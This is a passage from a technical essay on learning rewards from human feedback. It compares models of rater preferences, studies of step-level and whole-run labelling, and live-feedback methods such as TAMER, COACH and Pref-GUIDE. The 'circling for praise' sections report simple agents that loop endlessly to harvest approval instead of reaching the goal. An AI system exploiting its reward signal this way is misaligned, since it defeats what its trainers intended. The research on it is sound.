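| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the score worked, but a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward function and wouldn't need raters. Training raters is more practical, but people trained on regret in the delivery game didn't follow it more closely in a new game about a spaceship than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the trained participants were tired, and they did report more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return. The untrained group's answers also fitted the regret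 model fairly well already, which left less room for improvement.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither of the alternative questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, meant to make people consider where the van ended up, moved their answers towards regret instead. The experiments suggest that wording can matter, but they are a poor guide to which wording is best, because each group had only nine or ten people and a few unusual raters could account for some of the differences.

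Even when raters follow a model, the reward function learned from their answers can be poor if the model loses information. After training in the delivery game, the partial-return group's answers fitted the partial-return model better than the control group's did, yet the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the kind of ambiguity that lets an agent walk back and forth forever. Training people on regret improved the learned reward functions, even in the spaceship game, where their answers had not moved measurably closer to the regret model.

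### Which future the rater should predict

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best possible play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic the less raters know about the task. It may be very unrealistic for a robot's motor commands, because it is possible that nobody knows the best sequence, and finding it may be the reason for training the robot.

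Assmus and colleagues reply that, in SP3O's model of preferences, the rater only has to estimate how the policy they are watching would continue, and doesn't need to know the best play. Someone who has watched a robot for a while can predict what it will do in the next few seconds without knowing how an ideal robot would move. For example, if it is heading for the goal, it will probably get closer.

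This demand is more modest, but it is still difficult to meet for a single action. One step shows almost nothing about how the policy behaves, so the rater must have learned that from other clips, and the policy keeps changing during training. The evidence for SP3O is also of little use for judging how human raters would do, because the preferences again came from a program. In three simulated robot tasks, the algorithm did better than its competitors on the longest episodes with at least one of the segment lengths tried. But the program voted 50 times on each pair, far more than a person would have the patience for. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, the paper's settings require about 4.5 million votes per training run. At four seconds a vote, that would take a person 5,000 hours. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest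 that AI feedback could replace some human feedback.

The right answer can also depend on whose future the rater predicts. Action A leads to a state worth 10 to an agent that knows how to use it. If the current policy would earn only 1 from that state, then B is the better action for that policy, and a rater who understands this will choose B 88% of the time. The rater who wrongly thought the state was worth 1 chooses B just as often, so a developer who sees only the answers can't tell the two raters apart. The answer "B" is useful for improving the current policy, but it goes out of date once the agent learns to use the state A leads to, and an agent trained to avoid A will get less practice at using that state.

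## How well people judge frames, clips, steps and whole runs

The evidence only partly supports the idea that people judge longer stretches of behaviour better than single actions, even though a rater who sees only one action has to guess what will follow. People struggle with very short clips when they have only a few seconds to answer and little information. But trained annotators with a written list of what to look for can agree very closely about single steps, perhaps more closely than other annotators agree about whether a whole run succeeded.

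### Single frames and short clips

For their main results, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per simulated robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. When the researchers retrained the robots on comparisons of single time steps instead, performance changed a great deal, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to give the same results.

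In that test, a program, not a person, supplied all 700 answers in each of the five runs per task by checking which option had the higher true reward. A still picture can't confuse a program, so the result shows only that a single frame carries less information per comparison. That is unsurprising, since 700 pairs of clips cover between 21,000 and 84,000 time steps, and 700 pairs of frames cover 1,400. The program also compared only the rewards earned in the two frames, so the test doesn't measure how well anyone can predict what an action would lead to.

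Christiano and colleagues observed informally that raters spent most of their time on very short clips just understanding the situation, while for longer clips the time needed grew roughly in line with length. Comparing two short clips was therefore nearly as fast as comparing two frames, and much more useful. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per clip but less useful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

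### How good the human answers were

The raters in these experiments had help. Those who judged Atari games first played the game for five minutes because, according to the instructions, it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. For each robot, raters were told what counted as better. With the one-legged Hopper, for example, they had to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and use its height to break ties. They also had to ignore what might come next: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This amounts to judging clips by something close to what the previous section called partial return.

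With this guidance, people's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful on most robot tasks. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where people's answers were more useful, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of program answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program answers. Christiano and colleagues list possible reasons, including mistakes, disagreement among contractors, and uneven working speeds, which concentrated the answers on a few parts of the game. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single training run.

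The reward model also made an allowance for mistakes. It assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(first clip preferred) = 0.9 · σ(difference in scores) + 0.05

The predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores. Suppose the first clip scores 5 points higher and a tired rater picks the second. This answer pulls the scores together with almost the greatest possible force under the ordinary formula, but about nine times less under the adjusted one.

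That allowance didn't make human feedback work in Qbert, a game in which a character hops between blocks to change their colour. An agent trained on the program's answers eventually played almost as well as one trained on the real score, but an agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by showing raters longer clips.

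### Clips that look the same

Clips of the same length can be easy or hard to compare depending on what they show. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) ran into this in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* when they taught simulated robot arms to close doors and windows. Their method trains a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, then adapts it to a new task with a few more. When a program made the comparisons, the method generally matched an earlier one, PEBBLE, with a twentieth as many. A person could therefore supply enough comparisons, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door.

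The trouble came from how the method chose which pairs of clips to show people. It trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most. Such pairs should be informative, but the two clips often looked identical to people because they differed only slightly in the angles of the arm's joints. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random. People still made mistakes, so the researchers also let the policy train for longer between feedback sessions. In the door and window tasks, it trained for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. They hoped the extra training would show more of what the reward model had led the policy to do.

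People also can't judge some skills until the robot has learned the ones they depend on. For example, they can't tell whether it is moving a block to the right place before it has learned to pick the block up.

The main human experiment had only one user, an expert who knew both the method and the tasks. The user seldom skipped a question and mostly agreed with the task's true reward function. In the harder tasks, the user skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes with the new method than with PEBBLE. The new method's earlier training had already steered the arm towards the objects, so late in training the user might compare a closed window with an open one. With PEBBLE, the user might still be comparing two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

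In another test, four users each trained a simulated arm to reach a target, and the results began to suffer once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward. This figure is only a rough guide because there were just four users, and it also depends on what counts as a mistake. The reward in this task is higher the closer the arm is to its target throughout the clip. A user might prefer an arm that starts far away but heads straight for the target over one that starts close and drifts off. That answer counts as wrong, though it is sensible if the user was thinking about what would happen next.

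### Whether a whole run succeeded

People disagree even about finished runs, which they can judge without predicting anything. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs in which AI agents carried out tasks on simulated Android phones. Nine graduate students judged whether the runs had succeeded, with two to four judging each run. They could play back a video, inspect every screenshot and read the agent's reasoning. On average, two students judging the same run agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

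A percentage like this is hard to interpret by itself because two people will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters agree on 91% of an agent's steps. If each calls half the steps good, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.82. But if each calls 90% of the steps good, chance would give 82% agreement (both say "good" 81% of the time and both say "bad" 1% of the time), and kappa is 0.5. Correcting for chance matters when people rate single steps, because most steps in a competent agent's run may be fine.

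According to the final labels, about 53% of the phone runs succeeded. If the annotators marked success and failure in the same proportions, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, and the 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. This is good agreement, but any two annotators would still disagree on about one run in nine.

### Single steps with the whole run in view

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement about much smaller units. The benchmark has 305 computer tasks, each divided into an average of 9.2 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The idea comes from mathematics, where annotators mark each step of a solution. For every step of a run, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on and whether it was feasible. If it was, the annotator also recorded whether the step made progress towards the subgoal and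 whether the step completed it. A more experienced reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers, and the two then compared notes. Kappa, calculated from their labels before that comparison, ranged from 0.847 to 0.987.

This suggests that people can judge single steps, though it doesn't prove that steps are easier to judge than whole runs, since the two studies used different tasks and different people. The information the annotators had probably explains much of the result. They worked through the entire run, so they could check what a click had led to. They also had a list of subgoals, so they could judge a step against a subgoal instead of the final goal. For example, they could decide whether opening a menu helped to "export the chart as an image" without having to predict how a hundred-step task would end.

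Agreement was lowest on feasibility and progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. An option may seem not to exist if it is in an unopened submenu. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, people may reasonably disagree about whether it is progress. Of the four questions, progress is the closest to asking whether an action was good. Completion is more often visible on the screen, and agreement on it was higher, with a kappa of 0.940.

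The OSWorld-Pro annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task, and spent more than 5,000 person-hours producing 67,264 labels, or about four and a half minutes per label. At that rate, judging the million or so choices in the Enduro example would take about 75,000 hours instead of 1,100. The annotators all had at least six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents, and had passed tests in English and Linux.

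### Single steps with a rubric

Annotators can judge a step without seeing what happens later if someone has already described what a good step looks like. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such descriptions to grade each turn of an agent's run, where a turn is one round of thinking, acting and reading the result. The grades cover whether the agent pursues the right goal, works efficiently, makes good use of the information it has, and checks its results. Each task has its own rubric, which describes what earns a high or low grade. For example, when an agent has to reconcile three sales files, reading all three in one call earns a high grade for efficiency, while reading one file line by line earns a very low one.

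Human experts wrote the rubrics for 40 of the 320 tasks, and a language model wrote the rest in the same style. Wu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.874 among the experts. In a separate check of the grading model, three professionals scored 50 turns with the same rubrics, seeing each run only up to the turn they were scoring so that they couldn't use hindsight.

A rubric helps annotators agree partly because it settles in advance questions they might otherwise argue about. If someone who knows the solution has decided that a good agent reads the files together, the annotator only has to check whether it did. An accountant can write a rubric for a sales report because they know how to reconcile one, but there may be nobody who could write a rubric for a robot's motor commands. Raters who score actions live, without a rubric or time to look back, have much less to guide them.

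### How closely model judges match people

Because human labels are expensive, all three of these 2026 studies also tested language models as judges. OSWorld-Pro has the most detailed comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and the second, independent set of human labels. It scores both by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives a rare answer such as "not feasible" as much weight as a common one.

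| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Human macro-F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model comes close to human performance on the two questions where people agree most, but does much worse on the other two. It uses the "not feasible" label too rarely (5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% in the human labels). But it is almost as good as a person at deciding which subgoals the agent had completed by the end of a run (94.1% correct, compared with 95.6%). Judging the whole set costs about $250.

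In ClawTrack, the grading model's scores correlated at 0.912 with the averaged human scores, with a kappa of 0.851. This is a much closer match than GPT-5.6 Sol achieved on progress, perhaps because the rubrics left less to decide.

On the phone runs, Wang, Gu and colleagues tried six judging methods with five language models each. Accuracy against the final human labels ranged from 76% to 91%. The 88.4% agreement between people can't be compared directly with these figures, because it measures how often two annotators gave the same label, not how often each was right. If annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 88.4% agreement means that each graduate student was right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the best model judge. In the cases that nearly all the methods got wrong, judges based on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successful runs, while those based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B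 mostly accepted failed ones.

### Whether the labels predict the outcome

Two people can agree about a step and both be wrong about how it affects the run. A label has to be connected with what the agent achieves to be useful for training.

For whole runs, there is some evidence that reward sources that match human labels more often produce better agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, each time with a different source of reward. A rule-based checker matched human labels 94.6% of the time, and the agent it trained reached a success rate of 54.6% on the easier tasks. A judge that matched them 92.2% of the time produced an agent that reached 45.4%, and two judges that each matched them 88.8% of the time produced agents that reached 42.6% and 39.9%. However, the checker had an unfair advantage because the researchers also used it to score the finished agents.

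In ClawTrack, a model rather than people scores the steps. The average step score for a run has a correlation of 0.466 with success at the task, so it accounts for about 22% of the variation in success. Some agents make irrelevant searches and still find the right answer, while others work sensibly for most of a run and fail because they didn't check the final result.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for their high step scores. On passing a task at least once in three attempts, the largest model scored 86 with the high-scoring runs and 67 with the random ones, apparently out of 229 tasks. The two smaller models scored 10 and 16 higher with the high-scoring runs. Part of these gains is to be expected, because a run needs a good step score to pass in ClawTrack. But the average score for the outcome alone also rose,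 from 0.55 to 0.64 in the largest model, so choosing runs by step score must have picked out something that helps an agent finish its work.

In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the runs of 14 models. Models with a larger share of steps that made progress generally completed more tasks, with a correlation of about 0.78. But Qwen 3.8 27B made progress on 80.0% of its steps and completed 32.1% of its tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol made progress on 78.9% and completed 74.8%. The subgoals have to be completed in order, so an agent that gets stuck on one can fail even if its earlier steps were good. Conversely, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one run despite spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

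All these step scores come from models, and the OSWorld-Pro figures rely on the progress labels that GPT-5.6 Sol gets wrong much more often than people do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave using step labels like theirs as rewards to future work. None of the results above comes from a direct test of human judgment, in which people would label a step without seeing what came next, and the agent would then continue from that point many times to measure how often it succeeded.

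## Scoring each action as it happens

In an older method, a person watches the agent work and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, while the agent carries on. Researchers call these signals *evaluative feedback*. The trainer doesn't write labels or compare attempts, so nobody has to restore a starting state for a second attempt. The trainer also doesn't have to be good at the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) cites agents that learned Atari games this way and ended up playing better than their trainers.

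The hard part is deciding what a trainer's key press means. "Good" could be a reward for this one action, a forecast of where the action will lead, a sign that the agent is improving, or a label marking the action as correct. Each interpretation leads to a different algorithm, and an algorithm based on the wrong one can teach an agent the opposite of what its trainer intended.

### TAMER

TAMER ("training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement"), which dates from 2008, first works out which action a person's signal was about, since people react late. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They tried TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so about 18 actions fell inside that window, and the algorithm spread each signal evenly over them. Knox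 and Stone, who invented TAMER, used a slower task in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, with moves that lasted about 0.8 seconds, so a signal could refer to two moves at most.

TAMER then trains a model, Ĥ(s, a), to predict the signal H(s, a) that the person would give for action a in state s. Training minimises the squared error over the actions rated so far:

Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

In each new state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The person keeps watching and pressing keys, and the model keeps adjusting. Once the model is good enough, the agent can continue without the person.

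### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

The agent ignores the approval its later actions might earn, so its discount factor is 0. This makes sense if the trainer already considers an action's later consequences when scoring it. The approval then works like an action value, and adding later approval would count those consequences twice.

The agent's success therefore depends on the trainer's foresight. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, a trainer who reacts only to the point A loses will disapprove of A, and the agent will choose B. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a simulated grid world, where TAMER did badly when the signal was just the immediate reward.

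In exchange, the learning problem is much easier. Predicting a signal is ordinary supervised learning, with no need to work out long-term consequences. But Knox and Stone point out that the model can then represent only a way of behaving, not the goal behind it. If something blocks the route the agent has learned, it has no reason to look for another, and it won't discover a route better than the one its trainer had in mind. An agent that looked ahead could do both with a very simple signal, such as −1 for every step until it arrives. (The same narrow horizon appeals to researchers who propose one-step approval as a safety measure.)

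### Circling for praise

Treating approval as a reward and letting the agent maximise the total causes problems because people tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Some of the Tetris agents could hardly clear a line, and their trainers still mostly praised them.

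Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and earn an average of 0.5 points of praise per step. Without discounting, circling forever earns infinite praise, while reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is still worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points, which may be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. The earlier agent that walked back and forth because its advantage scores were too high had the same problem.

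They tested it first with the car, which has to rock between two hills to gather speed. They had a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the approval predicted by the models that 19 people had trained, using 15 different discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 cars ended up failing to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted cars, and all five were going round in a loop. All 19 collected more predicted approval per episode than they had with a discount factor of 0, so the fault lay in the objective rather than in the algorithm's ability to maximise it.

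Those 19 people had trained agents that didn't look ahead, and they might have used the keys differently with agents that did. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, with the discount factor set before training began. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned to reach the goal. The difference was highly significant between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006), but not between 0 and 0.7. The trainers who succeeded at high discount factors had punished more relative to praise, and one complained that only the punishment key worked. Still, 35 of the 42 approval models contained at least one loop that earned net praise, including half of the models from trainers who mostly punished.

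Knox and Stone (2014) later found that they could partly solve this problem by stopping the task from ending. If reaching the goal only sends the agent back to the start, the agent can still earn praise afterward. This change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, and agents that looked ahead could then learn from people successfully. But the solution relied on an algorithm that updated its estimates for every state equally often. *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* also reports that when the algorithm updated nearby states more often, generous praise caused the problem again. This matters for larger problems, where an algorithm can't sweep through every state.

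### The same action, praised and then punished

TAMER also assumes that the trainer's standard doesn't change, so that a given action in a given state deserves the same signal throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues doubted this. Earlier studies had found that trainers gave less feedback as training went on, which could mean that they expected more of a better agent or that they were tired.

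To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, people moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats. The dog ignored this feedback because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but didn't take the shortest route, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third and last episode, the dog always took the alright route.

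The three groups rated the first step of the last episode differently, though they should have rated it alike if feedback depended only on the action. The average rating was +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage explains this pattern. Their measure is close to the regret model of comparisons, but it uses the agent's current behaviour as the baseline. They illustrate it with three actions of increasing value. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10 points, and the dog already behaves perfectly everywhere else. If the dog nearly always takes the bad route, the state value is about 0 and the alright route has an advantage of about +6. Once it nearly always takes the good route, the state value is about 10 and the alright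 route has an advantage of about −4.

| What the dog has been doing | State value in the example | Advantage of the alright route | Average signal in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad route | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright route | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The middle row doesn't match the advantage. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of 0, yet people clearly punished it. On average, they punished it slightly more than they punished the good dog's lapse, though the difference wasn't significant. Perhaps they were annoyed that two episodes of feedback had changed nothing. The experiment is good evidence that people judge an action against the agent's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that their signals equal the advantage.

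### COACH

If the signal is an advantage, an algorithm can use it directly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. COACH, or "convergent actor-critic by humans", replaces the critic with the person. After each signal f, it changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

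θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for common actions getting more updates. Suppose a policy gives three actions equal probability, with one adjustable preference for each and α at 0.3. A signal of +1 raises the chosen action's probability from 33% to about 40%, and a signal of −1 lowers it to about 27%. No feedback counts as a signal of 0, which leaves the policy unchanged.

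On average, this update follows the slope of the expected return if the signal equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition because it subtracts V(s), which is the same for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But the trainer can't see the policy's probabilities and has to guess them by watching the agent.

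For a fast robot, COACH also has to account for the trainer's reaction delay. It assigns each signal to the action taken a fixed time earlier, about 0.2 seconds in the robot tests. It also shares the signal with older actions through an *eligibility trace*, a running total of past gradients that fades at each step. The weight of an old action halved in about 0.45 seconds for ordinary signals but took almost four minutes to halve for a special +4 signal, which let the trainer reward everything the robot had just done.

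The robot learned five behaviours with a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave the +4. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills. This was more a demonstration than a fair test, because the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

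TAMER treats a trainer's signal as a measurement of how good an action is, so praise can make a robot abandon the action it was praised for. In one case, a trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid presses of the praise key, and then to drive forward near a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer praised it once. If the model predicts 3 for staying and 2 for driving, a single point of praise is lower than predicted and can pull the estimate for staying below 2. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

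### When the signal means something else

MacGlashan and colleagues then compared TAMER, COACH and Q-learning on three kinds of simulated feedback. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates action values by adding up discounted rewards. The task was to cross a grid from one corner to another while avoiding six penalty squares.

| What the signal meant | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
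| Task points: +5 at the goal, −1 on a penalty square | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with an eligibility trace |
| Correct action: +1, with +5 at the goal and −1 on a penalty square | Failed | Learned best | Learned well |
| Advantage over the current policy | Mostly struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

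Each algorithm did best on the signal it was designed for. The second row is another case of circling for praise. The shortest safe route takes nine moves and is worth about 12 points at Q-learning's discount factor of 0.99. Stepping off the start square and back forever is worth about 50 points, because it earns a point every second move and wrong moves on safe squares aren't penalized.

Shah and colleagues found a gap in COACH's guarantee, although COACH looks the most tolerant of the methods. It ignores the task's discount factor, so it can settle on a poor policy when the signals are rewards or marks for correct actions. In their example, one path gives 10 points at once and the other gives 4 and then 10. An agent with a discount factor below 0.6 should take the first path, but COACH acts as if later points were worth as much as immediate ones and takes the second. Their variant, E-COACH,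 multiplies each update by the discount factor raised to the number of steps so far. They prove that it converges for any of the three kinds of signal, provided the trainer sticks to one kind.

Human trainers may not all give feedback in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, others mainly punished mistakes, and some gave very little feedback. Another study changed what people meant by silence just by telling them whether the agent would take it as approval or disapproval.

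### Feedback as a vote

A third reading ignores how strong a signal is. In Advise, a method from 2013, each signal is a label that says "right" or "wrong" about an action, and the label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is a good one is

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

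With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives 80%, two give 94%, and a "right" and a "wrong" cancel out, leaving 50%. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing and no number of labels makes a difference.

Advise multiplies these probabilities by those of the agent's own policy, which is learned from the task's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the agent's own policy drives forward 70% of the time and waits 30% of the time. If the trainer has labelled waiting "right" once and driving "wrong" once, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for waiting and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for driving. After rescaling, the agent waits 63% of the time.

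Zhang, Torabi and colleagues classify Advise differently in two surveys. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats the labels as direct statements about the policy, while their 2021 survey puts Advise among the methods that interpret feedback as reward. The earlier description fits the formula better, because Advise never adds up the labels that future actions would earn. The agent therefore can't gain by going in circles to collect positive labels, and extra praise can't make it abandon a good action.

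But Advise, like TAMER, assumes a fixed standard. Suppose people give the virtual dog ten "right" labels for the alright route while it is still an improvement. They will have to give ten "wrong" labels to bring the tally back to zero, and until then the old praise counts in favour of a route they no longer want.

### Turning live ratings into comparisons

GUIDE, a 2024 method, brought live feedback to harder visual tasks. A person continuously rates the agent on a scale from −1 to 1, and the agent learns from both the ratings and the task's sparse reward. Meanwhile, a model learns to predict the ratings and supplies them once the person leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused GUIDE's data from 50 people, each of whom had guided agents through five minutes of bowling, ten of searching for treasure, and ten of one-on-one hide and seek.

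Ji and Chen looked for moments at least 100 time steps apart in which the agent saw and did nearly the same thing, and found that the same person had often rated them very differently. The pattern was weaker in bowling. They suspect that people praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal, which would match what happened with the virtual dog. But fatigue or inattention could also make the ratings inconsistent, and their evidence, which consists of plots and example images, doesn't distinguish between these causes.

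A model that predicts raw ratings has to average over such contradictions. Ji and Chen's remedy, Pref-GUIDE, compares only ratings given close together. It forms 45 pairs from ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds. The higher-rated behaviour in each pair counts as preferred, and differences under 5% of the scale count as ties. A reward model then learns from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. If someone rates two behaviours 0.6 and 0.2 early on, and −0.1 and −0.5 after becoming stricter, both comparisons still favour the first behaviour. The conversion can't remove every distortion, because behaviours a few seconds apart may still start from situations of different value.

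After the person left, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the other tasks. Ji and Chen reported results separately for the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, whose feedback had proved more useful in the original study. With ratings from those 15, the converted comparisons beat GUIDE's rating model in all three tasks. With ratings from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Dropping either the five-second limit or the allowance for ties made the agents perform worse.

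A second version trains a separate reward model for each person and combines all 50 models' votes on every pair. It gave the best results with both groups, and it beat a reward function written by experts in the treasure hunt and hide and seek. Part of that gain must come from using 50 people's feedback instead of one person's. A single model trained on everyone's data is a fairer comparison, and it did better in bowling but worse in the other two tasks.

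Changing standards also cause a problem that the conversion doesn't address. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee that adding an extra signal to a task's reward won't change the best policy applies only if the signal has a particular form and stays fixed during training. How quickly the signal can change before it destabilises the learner remains an open question.

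## What other agents add to the problem

A label on an action can go out of date because the trainer's standards have changed or because the agent has learned to make better use of the state the action leads to. When other agents share the environment, a label can also go out of date because one of them has changed, even if neither the trainer nor the agent being trained has.

### Two robots at a doorway

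Researchers usually describe such a situation as a *Markov game*. The players share one set of states, and each has its own actions. In each state s, all players choose their actions at the same time, and these choices form the *joint action* a. The state and joint action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each player i receives its own reward, rᵢ(s, a), which depends on everyone's choices. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, and in a two-player contest, one player's gain is the other's loss.

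A player controls only its own part of the joint action, so the value of its action is an average over what the others might do:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over a₋ᵢ, the possible joint actions of the other agents, and π₋ᵢ is the probability that they choose each one. Their policies determine both what they do now and what they will do for the rest of the episode.

Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. If exactly one goes, both earn 10 points. If both go, they collide and each loses 5. If both wait, neither earns anything. When the partner goes with probability p, the two actions are worth

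go: −5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 15p

wait: 10p

Going is the better choice only when p is below 0.4.

| Chance that the partner goes | Value of going | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | −2 | 8 |

The episode ends after this one choice, so the rater has no later moves to predict, just as with a chatbot's reply. But a video of a robot driving forwards doesn't show whether that was a good decision. That depends on how often the partner goes, and one video shows the partner doing only one thing.

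Suppose raters know the partner well and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. When the partner goes 20% of the time, about 99 in 100 raters prefer "go" to "wait", and the reward model learns to score "go" 5 points higher. The partner then learns to go 80% of the time. "Go" is now 10 points worse than "wait", but the reward model still scores it 5 points higher.

Two robots can also do this to each other. If both start by going 20% of the time, each earns 3 points on average. Raters correctly tell both to go more often, since either robot would gain if it alone changed. But if both follow this advice until they always go, they collide every time and lose 5 points each. When both go with the same probability p, each averages 20p − 25p² points, which peaks at 4 when p is 0.4. So following the old labels raises the average until p reaches 0.4, then lowers it.

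Fresh labels solve this only if raters can keep up with the partner, which may be a person, as in DeepMind's simulated 3D world. The partner may also leave. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) reviews what happens when agents come and go, tasks appear and disappear, or an agent's abilities change. Most methods for assigning credit assume a fixed team in a stable environment. In a small simulation of robots fighting wildfires, Saleh Abadi and Soh found that these changes made learning unstable and performance worse. They attribute this to wrongly assigned credit, but robots that have to stop and recharge also face a harder task, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

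### Who earned the result

When one robot goes and the other waits, both earn 10 points, and the score doesn't show what either contributed. Neither does a rating that marks a team's whole run as a success. If every agent gets the same credit, an agent that did nothing useful learns to repeat its behavior.

A 2017 algorithm called COMA ("counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients") deals with this by comparing what happened with what would have happened on average if one agent had chosen again and the others had not. Agent i's credit is

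Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | s) · Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

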